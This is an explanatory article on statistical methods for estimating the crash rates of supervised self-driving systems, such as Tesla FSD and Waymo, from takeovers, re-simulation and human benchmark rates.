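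Like any collection of takeovers, this one omits the errors that drivers missed. It also omits the miles driven between takeovers, so it can't be used to calculate a rate. Some drivers contributed far more takeovers than others. Wang and Zhou note that their observations don't establish what would have happened if the system had stayed on. An analyst would need to re-simulate the clips to find out how many of the 749 takeovers prevented a crash.

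### Estimating the catch rate

The catch rate shows how good the supervisors were. To calculate it, an analyst compares the crashes they prevented with the ones they let through:

catch rate = prevented crashes ÷ (prevented crashes + realised crashes that the system could have avoided)

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles, its drivers prevent 45 crashes, and 15 crashes happen. In nine of the 15, another vehicle rear-ended the car while it waited at a light. One happened because the supervising driver swerved needlessly. The other five were system errors that the driver failed to correct. The catch rate is 45 ÷ (45 + 5), or 90%.

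The 90% figure is suitable for judging the drivers, but the earlier formula requires the share of all would-be crashes that they prevented, including the nine that nobody in the car could have avoided. That share is 45 ÷ 59, or 76%, which gives 5.9 crashes per million miles without supervision. Adding the 45 prevented crashes to the 14 that happened gives the same rate. Using 90% in the formula would wrongly give 14 per million.

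The catch rate adds nothing to the estimate for the fleet it came from, because calculating it already requires the number of prevented crashes. But a company could re-simulate every takeover in a sample of its cars, work out the catch rate, and apply it to the crash record of the whole fleet. It could also follow the rate over time to see whether drivers are paying less attention. Both uses need a lot of data. With 45 crashes prevented and five missed, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%, so drivers could be failing to prevent as few as 3% of crashes or as many as 22%.

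In Waymo's 2019 figures, operators prevented 27 contacts and 19 happened under their supervision, so they prevented roughly 59% of the total. The share varied greatly by type of contact. Operators prevented at least 12 of the 15 angled collisions, but at most two of the 15 rear-end ones.

Schwall and colleagues warn that the performance of Waymo's operators doesn't predict how well drivers in general would avoid collisions, and they expect the operators to do better than someone driving an ordinary car. Waymo chose people with good driving records, trained them in defensive driving and taught them about fatigue. It also had strict rules about phones and continually monitored operators for drowsiness. Waymo's catch rate therefore can't be used for Tesla's customers, especially because a small error in the catch rate greatly changes the estimate.

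Missed errors that happen not to cause a crash can also make the driver's catch rate look too high. Suppose a system tries to run 1,000 red lights, and cross traffic would turn one attempt in 50 into a crash. Drivers stop the car 900 times and miss the other 100. The 900 takeovers prevent 18 crashes and the 100 missed errors lead to two, so the catch rate is 90%. An analyst who counted all 900 takeovers as prevented crashes would compare them with the two actual crashes and get 99.8%, leaving out the 98 red lights that the car ran without hitting anything.

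In a fleet a tenth of that size, drivers would miss only ten red lights, and probably none of those would lead to a crash. An analyst would then calculate a catch rate of 100%, even after weighting every takeover correctly.

A company could search its recordings for red lights that its cars ran without a takeover. If drivers caught 900 of these errors and missed 100, the counts would give the 90% catch rate directly, without waiting for a crash. The driving software can't do this search alone, because it would often fail to recognise the same lights. The company would need accurate maps, a slower and better model, or people watching a random sample of junctions.

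### Do supervisors pay less attention as systems improve?

Researchers have long expected the catch rate to fall as automation gets better. *Buzz Buzz* (2026), a paper on vibrating alerts for drivers, cites the "automation conundrum" that Endsley described in 2019, in which people overseeing more reliable automation are less likely to know what is going on and to be able to take over. In *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Osyk (2019) argue that test drivers find it harder to keep a car safe as its software matures, and that a company has to allow for this when it argues that its road tests are safe.

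*Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulator in Munich. Forty-five people each made five 25-minute city drives with a driver-assist system that needed constant supervision. For 22 of them, the system drove without a fault. For the other 23, it met five situations per drive that it couldn't handle, and each time it gave four seconds' warning and switched off.

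Near the end of the last drive, the system failed without warning for every driver. It did not respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign and kept driving towards a construction barrier, while its display still showed it as active. At 30 km/h, drivers had almost six seconds from the sign to the barrier.

| | No earlier handovers (22 drivers) | Regular handovers (23 drivers) |
|---|---|---|
| Acted only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
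| Of those, came within 1.5 seconds of a collision | 8 | 4 |
| Hit the barrier | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had dealt with regular handovers reacted significantly sooner and trusted the system less. There were too few collisions to compare. The researchers also ran the two groups about six months apart instead of assigning people at random, and most participants were young men. Still, the result fits the theory, and it appeared after less than two hours of faultless driving. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that as systems reach their limits less often, the remaining failures are more likely to become dangerous.

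A simpler measure of attention, the share of time drivers looked away from the road, did not change significantly over the five drives. It was about 20% in both groups. The simulated car warned drivers who looked away for five seconds straight, or for ten seconds in any 30, which probably prevented a larger change. Among drivers who had no handovers, single glances away from the road seemed to get longer, but the researchers did not test this statistically.

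Field trials with real cars gave similar but less consistent results. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), 29 people drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the system on than with it off. Two of the three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start.

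In the other trial, 14 people new to Autopilot drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial attention reminders rose by 26%, while the rate at which warnings escalated fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to respond just before the warnings escalated. Around the time of the reminders, they spent more time looking away, doing other things or driving with both hands off the wheel. A company that looked only at escalated warnings would have concluded that its drivers were becoming more attentive.

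Tesla argues that drivers supervise FSD well. On North American highways in 2025, the cabin camera detected 0.44 signs of fatigue per 1,000 miles with FSD, and 1.34 with manual driving in cars with active safety features. Of 513 million lane changes that FSD made, only 2.5% came within seven seconds after an attention warning. In Europe, Tesla tracked where its engineering drivers looked before a lane change. They made at least one relevant check, such as a glance at a mirror, before 92% of changes to the right with FSD and 81% with manual driving. For changes to the left, the two figures differed by less than two percentage points.

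These figures are some evidence against the most pessimistic view, that people stop supervising altogether. Tesla's camera is also a better monitor than the steering-wheel sensor in the 2020 car. But a driver can be awake and reading messages, and the fatigue comparison doesn't allow for who used FSD or at what time of day. Drivers can also look away a good deal without getting many warnings, as the Munich simulator showed. The drivers in the European study worked for Tesla, although the company says demonstration drives with untrained drivers gave consistent results.

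None of these studies measures what share of a system's errors ordinary drivers catch on real roads. They indicate that drivers probably pay less attention as they get used to a system that seldom fails, but they don't show how many more crashes would result.

### When takeovers become rare

Here is how the problem might develop as a system improves. The figures are invented, and all the rates are per million miles.

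| Crashes without supervision | Catch rate | Prevented crashes | Realised crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 999 | 1 |
| 50 | 97% | 48.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 60% | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 30% | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The software becomes 200 times better between the first row and the third, yet the supervised car crashes twice as often. The system is good enough to make up for the driver's inattention only in the last row.

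The counterfactual intervention rate covers only the crashes the driver prevented, and it misses a larger share of the system's potential crashes with each row. In the top row it includes almost every crash the system would have had without supervision, but in the bottom row it includes only three in ten. A company that relied on takeovers alone to judge whether it was ready to remove the driver would then underestimate the risk by more than a factor of three.

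Adding the crashes that happened to those the driver prevented solves this problem, because when attention falls, some prevented crashes simply become actual ones. The total is still hard to estimate for a good system, because both kinds of crash are rare, but the driver's inattention doesn't bias it. This is a strong reason never to publish a takeover rate without the crash rate for the same miles.

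Measures based on critical takeovers have no such protection, because the miles between critical takeovers go up if owners notice fewer of FSD's errors, even if the software hasn't changed. Inattention can't plausibly explain the whole fivefold improvement on the FSD Community Tracker between versions 13.2.9 and 14, because drivers would have to be missing about 2,000 errors per million miles that they used to correct. If just one in 1,000 of those errors led to a major collision, FSD would have two more major collisions per million miles, about ten times the total rate that Tesla reports. The group of people reporting also changed between those versions, which may explain part of the improvement.

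In Tesla's figures, minor collisions (a sudden change in speed of at least 8 km/h, with no airbag deployment) fell by 40% to 43% per mile from 2024 to 2025 on each of the three types of non-highway road. All three falls were statistically significant. Inattention alone would have increased collisions, so the software almost certainly improved.

A 40% fall in collisions doesn't show that drivers stayed as attentive. Suppose drivers caught 95% of would-be collisions in 2024. Collisions would fall by 40% if the software's unsupervised collision rate fell by 40% and drivers still caught 95%, or if the unsupervised rate fell by 80% and drivers caught only 85%. Prevented collisions would fall by 40% in the first case and by 82% in the second, so re-simulating takeovers from 2024 and the later year would show which case was closer to the truth.

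Drivers' attention is likely to slip first on highways, where the driving is monotonous and the system has less to get wrong. But the 17% rise in FSD's major highway collisions is measured against only 29 collisions in 2024, and the true change could be anything from a 21% fall to a 75% rise. Minor highway collisions fell by 6%, which was not statistically significant either. Even with more than a billion highway miles in 2025, these data neither confirm nor rule out a decline in attention.

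## How many miles are needed, and which human crash rate to compare with

Re-simulation produces small counts, such as 13 contacts in Google's first California report and five airbag-level crashes in Waymo's 2019 data. The same software on the same roads could have produced different counts by chance. An analyst has to work out how far the true rate could be from the recorded one before comparing it with a human rate.

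### From a small count to a range of rates

Suppose that crashes, realised and prevented together, happen at a constant average rate and independently of one another. If a fleet should expect m of them over some distance, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of seeing exactly k:

P(k) = mᵏ × e⁻ᵐ ÷ k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is k × (k − 1) × … × 1. For k = 0 the formula simplifies to e⁻ᵐ. A system that averages r crashes per mile has an expected rn crashes in n miles, so its chance of having none is e⁻ʳⁿ. That chance is 5% when rn is 3.0. The 95% upper bound on the rate after n miles with no crashes is therefore 3/n, which is called the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of seeing no crashes would be below 5%. A fleet that drives 300,000 miles without a realised or prevented crash has ruled out, at 95% confidence, rates worse than about one per 100,000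 miles.

When the count, k, isn't zero, the expected count has a lower and an upper limit. The lower limit is the expected count at which k or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper limit is the one at which k or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. In a spreadsheet, the lower limit is CHISQ.INV(0.025, 2k)/2 and the upper limit is CHISQ.INV(0.975, 2k + 2)/2.

| Events counted | 95% range for the expected number | Top of the range ÷ bottom |
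|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 5 | 1.6 to 11.7 | 7.2 |
| 13 | 6.9 to 22.2 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 20.2 to 42.8 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 81.4 to 121.6 | 1.5 |

Google's 13 contacts came from 424,331 miles. Dividing 6.9 and 22.2 by that distance gives 16 to 52 contacts per million miles, or one every 19,000 to 61,000 miles. The next year's nine contacts in 635,868 miles give 6 to 27 per million, which overlaps the first range. If the true rate had not changed, a drop at least this large would happen by chance about one time in 18.

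Waymo's 2019 estimate of one airbag-level crash every 870,000 miles is based on seven crashes, two real and five simulated. The true figure could be anywhere from one every 420,000 miles to one every 2.2 million.

These ranges account only for chance. Errors in re-simulation add uncertainty, and so does clustering, for example if several contacts come from one confusing set of roadworks.

### Takeover-free streaks

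Tesla's software shows drivers how many miles they have gone on FSD without intervening. In July 2026 David Moss, who sells lidar equipment, reported 20,000 such miles in a Model 3 with version 14.2 (Richman 2026, *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved*). He had earlier gone 10,000 miles without intervening, and had crossed the country from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in the same way.

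Each mile of a streak like this is good evidence. The driver did nothing, so the car would presumably have done the same unsupervised, and the analyst doesn't need a re-simulation or a catch rate. But the streak is short. By the rule of three, 20,000 miles without a takeover rules out only rates worse than about one takeover every 6,700 miles.

Human crashes are much further apart. US police record roughly one for every 500,000 miles driven, so a person who drives 20,000 miles has about a 96% chance of avoiding one. A system that would crash ten times as often without supervision would still have about a 68% chance of driving that distance without one.

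The streaks that people report are also the longest ones. Suppose 100,000 owners each drive 20,000 miles with a system that needs a takeover every 2,000 miles on average. Each owner should expect ten takeovers, and the chance of having none is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. Four or five owners would still finish without a takeover. If one of them posted that record online, applying the rule of three to it would give an upper limit of one takeover per 6,700 miles, less than a third of the true rate. The rule works only if the analyst chooses the miles before knowing how they went. A fair count would follow a group of owners from a set date and include every mile they drove.

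A driver with a long streak also has a reason not to intervene. Moss had to put up with large potholes and some wandering around car parks, which another owner might have corrected. Tolerating clumsy driving lengthens a streak without any change in the software. A driver who hesitates to end a streak may also brake too late.

### Kalra and Paddock's estimate from crashes alone

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet must drive to prove its safety from crashes alone. They used another form of the rule of three. If a car has probability R of driving a mile without a failure, it has probability Rⁿ of driving n miles without one, and the fleet has driven far enough when Rⁿ falls to 5%. For the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, that takes 275 million miles without a death.

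A real fleet will have crashes, so we also need to know how far it must drive to measure its crash rate to within 20%, and how far to show that the rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers.

| Goal | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the rate is no worse than this, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
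| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show the rate is 20% lower than this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

In the middle row, the uncertainty depends only on how many events the fleet records. For x events, it is about 1.96 ÷ √x as a fraction of the count, so getting it down to 20% takes 96 events, however rare they are. The bottom row assumes a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% improvement. Detecting a 5% improvement in the death rate would raise the distance needed to 215 billion miles.

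Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph, a larger fleet than any they knew of. It would have needed 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion, so they concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before release. Their mileage estimates still hold, but their time estimates are out of date. Tesla's owners drove 1.9 billion miles with FSD in North America in the first ten months of 2025, a pace that covers 275 million miles in about six weeks, though all of those miles were supervised.

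The 275-million-mile calculation treats the car as a complete unknown before its first mile. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that nobody would put such a car on the road, and they start from what engineers can justify believing beforehand. Suppose tests of a simple backup system make engineers 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a person. Those are odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. For the remaining 10%, the researchers assume the worst case the engineers' belief allows, a car only just too dangerous to accept. That car has a 47% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, while the safer one has a 99% chance. Driving that far without a death therefore roughly doubles the odds to 19 to 1, so 69 million miles are enough instead of 275 million.

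The method can also require more miles than Kalra and Paddock do. Engineers who begin with only 10% confidence need 476 million miles. Because the required mileage depends so heavily on starting confidence, a regulator should ask for a good deal of evidence before accepting the 90% figure for software that a company trains on driving data and can't inspect line by line.

### What counting prevented crashes saves

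In the earlier example, the system would crash five times per million miles on its own, and drivers let only 0.5 of those crashes happen. Collecting 96 realised crashes would take 192 million miles, but counting prevented crashes as well would bring the total to 96 after about 19 million miles.

Counting takeovers reduces the miles needed by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − c), where c is the catch rate, the share of would-be crashes the supervising driver prevents. The reduction varies by type of crash because the catch rate does. Waymo's operators could seldom prevent rear-end collisions, so for those, counting takeovers adds almost nothing to the crash record.

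Showing that a system is much worse than a human driver takes fewer miles than showing that it is as good as one, because a better system produces fewer crashes to count. If the software alone would have 20 crashes serious enough for a police report per million miles, a million miles will yield about 20 crashes, counting both those that happened and those the driver prevented. The lower confidence limit for a count of 20 is 12, which is still several times the human rate.

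Counting prevented crashes does little to reduce the miles needed to compare fatal crash rates. A system as safe without supervision as a human driver would have about one fatal crash, prevented or real, in every 80 million miles or more, so a fleet would still have to drive about 250 million miles without one to show that it is that safe. Waymo's 6.1 million miles in 2019 included no severe crash, real or simulated. By the rule of three, that gives an upper bound of one severe crash per 2 million miles, which is about 40 times the rate at which people die on US roads.

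Weighting each takeover by its chance of a fatal crash helps a little, but the estimate then depends on how accurately the simulator predicts very unlikely outcomes, which is hard to check.

Tesla's customer fleet drives enough miles, but re-simulating its takeovers would be a large task. At the rate on the FSD Community Tracker, 250 million miles would produce about 128,000 critical takeovers and far more non-critical ones. Tesla would have to re-simulate them all or draw a random sample, and a smaller sample brings back the problem of small counts.

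### Reasoning from minor crashes to severe ones

Because minor crashes are common and severe ones rare, severe crashes can be estimated from the number of minor ones, but this assumes that the software's crashes have the same mix of severities as human crashes. For example, if people have one airbag crash for every 70 minor ones, then 70 minor crashes by the software would imply one airbag crash.

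The mix of minor and severe crashes among human drivers depends on the type of road. Between 2012 and 2014, a US study put cameras and sensors in the cars of 3,500 volunteers and recorded crashes whether or not anyone reported them. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) gives the study's crash rates, weighted to match the ages of US drivers. On freeways there were 20 minor crashes for each one that set off an airbag, and on other roads there were 94. If an analyst estimated a system's airbag crashes from its minor ones using the non-freeway ratio, and the system was used mostly on freeways, the estimate would be almost five times too low.

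The type of crash matters even more. Schwall and colleagues list how much each type contributes to all US collisions and to fatal ones:

| Type of crash | Share of collisions | Share of fatal collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 34% | 5% |
| Angled | 27% | 24% |
| Leaving the road, hitting a fixed object or rolling over | 20% | 27% |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 11% | 1% |
| Head-on, or sideswipe in opposite directions | 5% | 9% |
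| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 2% | 33% |

A collision with a pedestrian or cyclist is roughly 100 times as likely to be fatal as a rear-end collision. If a system had half as many rear-end collisions as human drivers but hit twice as many pedestrians, total collisions would fall by 15%, but fatal ones would rise by about 30%.

Driverless cars do have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that, over 56.7 million driverless Waymo miles, collisions between vehicles at junctions fell the most compared with the human rate. These collisions make up a smaller share of Waymo's crashes than of human drivers' crashes, so human ratios of minor to severe crashes can't be right for Waymo's cars, though they may well make the cars look more dangerous than they are.

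Estimating severe crashes separately for each type of collision is safer. The analyst estimates the rate of each type from the crashes that happened and those the driver prevented, takes the impact speeds from the simulations, and uses injury data to estimate how many would be severe. This still assumes that a type of collision missing from the minor crashes is missing from the severe ones too. A system that fails to recognise an overturned lorry might have no minor crashes of that kind, because it wouldn't brake for the lorry and would either hit it at full speed or pass without touching it. A human driver would usually brake at least a little.

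### Human crash rates, from any contact to deaths

The human crash rate depends on what counts as a crash. Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, estimated how often human drivers hit anything, using data from two research institutes on 5.6 million miles of ride-hail driving in San Francisco. In the study of volunteers that Goodall used, the "police-reportable" category covers crashes that did an estimated $1,500 of damage or jolted the car hard enough, even if nobody called the police. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues give a figure of 39,345 deaths in 3.3 trillion miles in 2024.

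| What counts | Human rate per million miles | Average miles between events | Clean miles needed to show a rate no worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash, ride-hail drivers in San Francisco | 64.9 | 15,400 | 46,000 |
| Any crash, volunteers across the US | 26 | 38,000 | 115,000 |
| Police-reportable or worse, reported or not | 6.7 | 150,000 | 450,000 |
| Police-reported crashes, 2013 | 1.9 | 530,000 | 1.6 million |
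| Reported injuries, 2013 | 0.77 | 1.3 million | 3.9 million |
| Crashes that set off an airbag, volunteers | 0.27 | 3.7 million | 11 million |
| Deaths, 2024 | 0.012 | 83 million | 250 million |

The police-reported rate has not moved much. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) gives about 2.1 per million miles.

Police records are missing many crashes. Goodall cites estimates that drivers never report 15% of injury crashes and that the police fail to log another 9%. For crashes with only property damage, both figures are 24%. Corrected for underreporting, Kalra and Paddock's figures are 3.8 crashes and 1.03 injuries per million miles. By contrast, a robotaxi company with cameras on every car knows about all of its crashes.

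The police-reported figure also counts each crash once, however many vehicles were in it, while a robotaxi company counts every crash that involves one of its cars. About 78% of collisions involve at least two vehicles, according to Schwall and colleagues' national shares, so the crash rate per vehicle is about 1.8 times the police figure. Correcting for this and for missing reports raises the police-reported rate from 1.9 to about 6.8 crashes per million miles, close to the 6.7 for the volunteers' cars. The match is partly luck, since the definitions differ, but it suggests that the corrections are about the right size.

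Insurance claims offer another benchmark. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a 2024 study compared third-party liability claims with a human rate calibrated to the same postcodes. Insurers know the mileage and location of many vehicles, but a liability claim requires someone to think the driver was at fault, so a car hit from behind usually adds nothing to the count.

The airbag rate in the table, 0.27 per million miles, is uncertain because it represents about nine crashes over the volunteers' 35 million miles, after weighting. The true rate could be half as high or nearly double. Tesla's tow-based estimate for the average US driver is more than five times higher.

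An average also hides large differences between places. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) found that freeway injury-crash rates differ about 3.5-fold between US cities. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe a driverless service in San Francisco whose early routes were in areas with fewer crashes than the city average. After the service opened commercially and moved into busier districts, the human crash rate on its streets was more than 30% above that average. Using the city average as the benchmark throughout would have made the cars look better than they were at first and worse later. Waymo employees wrote both papers, and the benchmarks may be used to judge Waymo's cars, but the data on human crashes are largely public, so others can check the calculations.

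Which drivers to include in the human benchmark is partly a policy choice. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark includes motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average, and drunk drivers, who are involved in 41% of fatal crashes. A system that only matches that average would be less safe than a sober person driving a car.

### Any contact against police-reported crashes

Waymo's 2019 takeovers and crashes implied 7.5 contacts per million miles without supervision. The cars look four times as dangerous as people when compared with the human rate of 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles. They look more than three times as safe when compared with the volunteers' 26 crashes of any kind per million miles, and almost nine times as safe when compared with Cruise's ride-hail drivers. The police-reported comparison is wrong because Waymo's count included a pedestrian walking into a stationary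 car, which nobody would report.

Of the three human crash rates, the volunteers' is probably the fairest comparison, though they drove everywhere from freeways to city centres and Waymo's cars stayed in the Phoenix suburbs.

Waymo (2023) made a similar point about its first million miles without a driver, proposing that a benchmark count only events people would typically report. Two of its collisions met that standard. With so few, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2 to 7.2 per million miles, a range that includes cars much safer than a person and cars a good deal worse. In June 2025, Waymo (2025) reorganised its public safety data around serious injuries, airbags and injuries of any kind, arguing that these measure safety directly.

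Severity is also the better basis for counting prevented crashes. A simulated collision never leads to a police report or an insurance claim, so an analyst using either benchmark has to guess which collisions people would have reported. Re-simulation indicates whether an airbag would have gone off, so the analyst can compare those crashes with human airbag crashes on the same kinds of road.

### Why miles from different software versions don't add up

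All these calculations assume one system with one crash rate, but companies change their software every few weeks or months. Suppose a fleet has driven 10 million miles, 500,000 on each of 20 versions, with no crashes, either actual or prevented by the driver. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 crashes per million miles for all versions pooled, but 6 for the latest version alone. If the latest update introduced a fault that would cause two crashes per million miles, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing no actual or prevented crashes in its 500,000 miles.

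When software improves, pooling has the opposite effect, because crashes from old versions stay in the average after engineers have fixed their causes. A company may then want to drop the old crashes. That is legitimate only if it also drops the miles that the old versions drove, because otherwise the crash rate would be too low.

One strict rule is to count only the current version's record. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence from the same software version, and says that data from earlier versions of machine-learned components probably can't support a claim, because nobody can explain what changed. This is the safest rule, but a company that updates its software monthly may never have enough miles on any version to show much about its safety.

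Zhao and colleagues calculated how much partial trust in an update helps to show that it is safe. Suppose version A has driven the 69 million miles without a death needed for 95% confidence, and engineers believe that version B is no worse.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further death-free miles B needs |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

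With 80% confidence in the update, version B needs more miles than A did. The calculation assumes only that B is probably no worse than A, so the engineers' 90% confidence in A's design doesn't carry over to B. More miles on A can even increase the number B needs. A very long clean record shows that A is extremely safe, but it doesn't help rule out the possibility that the update broke something, and in the worst case that possibility comes to dominate the calculation.

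The most recent work covers changes in the roads more fully than changes in the software. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their example, if assessors are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count as about 120 summer ones. Further winter driving adds less and less evidence. They leave software updates to future work. Updates are harder to assess because weather records can show that summer has less rain, but nothing comparable shows that new software has fewer faults.

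Another approach lets the failure rate vary over time. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) lists Poisson models of this kind, including one fitted to California's disengagement reports that showed the cars becoming more reliable. Zhao and colleagues accept such trends for planning tests but not for safety claims. A smooth curve fitted to past versions can't predict an update that makes the car worse.

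Insurers use credibility weighting to price risks with little history. They estimate a new group's rate as a weighted average of its own record and that of a larger, similar group, and give its own record more weight as data accumulate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies this method to 648 driverless crashes across four cities and three software versions. The method suits a company whose new version has driven few miles. But it assumes that the versions resemble one another, which is false in the case that matters most, when an update introduces a serious new fault.

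All of these methods assume the count of failures is known. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that records that note a failure but not its type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. A driving system's log should at least distinguish a missed hazard from needless braking. The paper discusses Waymo's re-simulation as a way to classify failures, but its model doesn't allow for mistakes in the classification. Prevented crashes need a method that handles uncertainty about both the count and the version it describes.

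Re-simulation, unlike crash records, lets a company test a new version on old takeovers, provided it has kept them out of training. The company should also replay ordinary driving in which nobody took over, because an update can create errors where the old version drove well.

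## Checking the estimate against cars that drive without a supervisor

When a company takes the supervisor out of its cars, nobody is left to prevent crashes, so all the system's crashes are recorded. Dividing those crashes by the miles driven gives the unsupervised crash rate directly. An analyst can compare this rate with an earlier estimate to see how accurate the estimate was.

Suppose re-simulation implies that a supervised fleet would have had 8 contacts per million miles without its drivers. The company then removes the drivers, and the cars cover another million miles. If the estimate is right, the number of contacts will fall between 3 and 14 about 97% of the time. Twenty contacts would suggest that the re-simulation wrongly counted some takeovers as harmless. A single contact would suggest that it predicted crashes that would never have happened.

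The comparison is fair only if the roads, the software and the definition of a contact stay the same. A company that moves its cars from the suburbs into a city centre will record more contacts even if its estimate was accurate. Companies also fix the mistakes that takeovers reveal, so the driverless car usually drives better than the version the estimate described. US reporting rules also changed in June 2025. They had required reports of any physical contact, but now, as Teoh and colleagues explain, minor damage has to pass a threshold closer to the one for police reports. A fleet's reported rate would therefore have dropped that month even if its cars drove no differently.

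Waymo made estimates of this kind partly to decide when to remove its drivers. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes "simulated deployments", in which the company re-simulates its driving logs to estimate how often its cars would collide in a given area with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares the result with human crash rates, alongside evidence from real driving.

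### Waymo's 2019 estimate and its driverless record

Combining the crash record with re-simulation gives an estimate of 7.5 contacts per million miles for Waymo's cars around Phoenix in 2019. Because of random variation alone, the true rate could be anywhere from 5.5 to 10.

The closest match in roads and software is the 65,000 miles that Waymo's cars drove there without a driver in 2019 and 2020. At 7.5 contacts per million miles, we would expect about 0.5 contacts over that distance. There was one, when another vehicle hit the back of a Waymo car that was slowing down. But Schwall and colleagues ended the period in September 2020 to include that collision, which raises the measured rate. One contact in 65,000 miles is also consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 86 per million miles.

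*Safety performance of the Waymo rider-only automated driving system*, by Victor, Kusano and colleagues, covers a larger record, the first million driverless miles in California and Arizona. Nobody reported an injury, and two collisions resembled those in a national database of police-recorded crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow. The 2019 data included 16 real or simulated contacts during supervised driving with at least a 10% chance of a minor injury, or 2.6 per million miles. Two serious collisions in a million miles fit that estimate, but they would also fit a rate several times lower.

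Only the later records are long enough to test the estimate. Teoh and colleagues list 372 crashes of driverless Waymo cars in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, when the broad reporting rule still applied. Waymo publishes its own totals for driverless cars, which had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026. Schwall and colleagues and Waymo both count a crash as airbag-level if an airbag goes off in any vehicle involved, so their definitions match most closely in the airbag row of the table.

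| Events per million miles | Estimate from supervised cars, Phoenix, 2019 | Driverless cars, all cities | Driverless cars, Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact | 7.5 | 7.4 | At most 4.8 |
| Possible injury (2019) or police-reportable (driverless) | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Airbag in any vehicle | 1.1 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

The close match in the first row is a coincidence, because the driverless total includes San Francisco, where Waymo's cars drove 16 million of the 50 million miles on much busier streets. For Phoenix alone, the study lists 136 crashes among all companies' automated cars, supervised or not. Even if all of them involved driverless Waymos, the rate would be 4.8 per million miles, which is below the estimate's range. The driverless figures are also slightly too low, because the researchers excluded events such as a parking barrier coming down on a car.

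For crashes that deployed an airbag, the estimate was almost four times the rate later recorded in Phoenix. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, since the 2019 count is consistent with rates from 0.5 to 2.4 per million miles and the Phoenix record with rates from 0.2 to 0.44. Location probably isn't the main reason either. Waymo's airbag rate varies only from 0.23 to 0.32 across its five cities, although the rate for human drivers that it uses for comparison is more than twice as high in Atlanta as in Los Angeles.

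### Why the estimate was too high

Nearly all of the gap comes from one type of crash. The next table splits the airbag-level crashes by type, with the number of crashes in brackets. The human column shows Waymo's benchmark for ordinary drivers covering the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | 2019 estimate, per million miles | Driverless to June 2026 | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
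| Angled, or at a junction | 0.82 (5) | 0.04 (12) | 0.89 (241) |
| Rear-end | 0.16 (1) | 0.13 (34) | 0.21 (57) |
| Head-on | 0.16 (1) | 0.03 (9) | 0.05 (13) |
| Single vehicle | 0 | 0 | 0.20 (54) |
| All others | 0 | 0.09 (24) | 0.23 (62) |

The categories don't match exactly, because the 2019 angled collisions include vehicles pulling out of driveways. Still, Waymo's driverless cars have had airbag-level collisions at junctions about one-twentieth as often as human drivers, whereas the estimate implied the rates would be about the same.

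Better software is the obvious explanation. Waymo adds takeovers to a library of scenarios on which it tests later versions, so its engineers were working on the same collisions that the re-simulation had found. In two of the four simulated angled crashes at this severity, a vehicle came out of a commercial driveway that the Waymo car couldn't see into. A later version could avoid many such crashes by slowing down near blind exits. When a company uses simulated crashes to improve its software, its earlier crash estimate will tend to be too high for the cars it eventually releases, even if the estimate was accurate when made.

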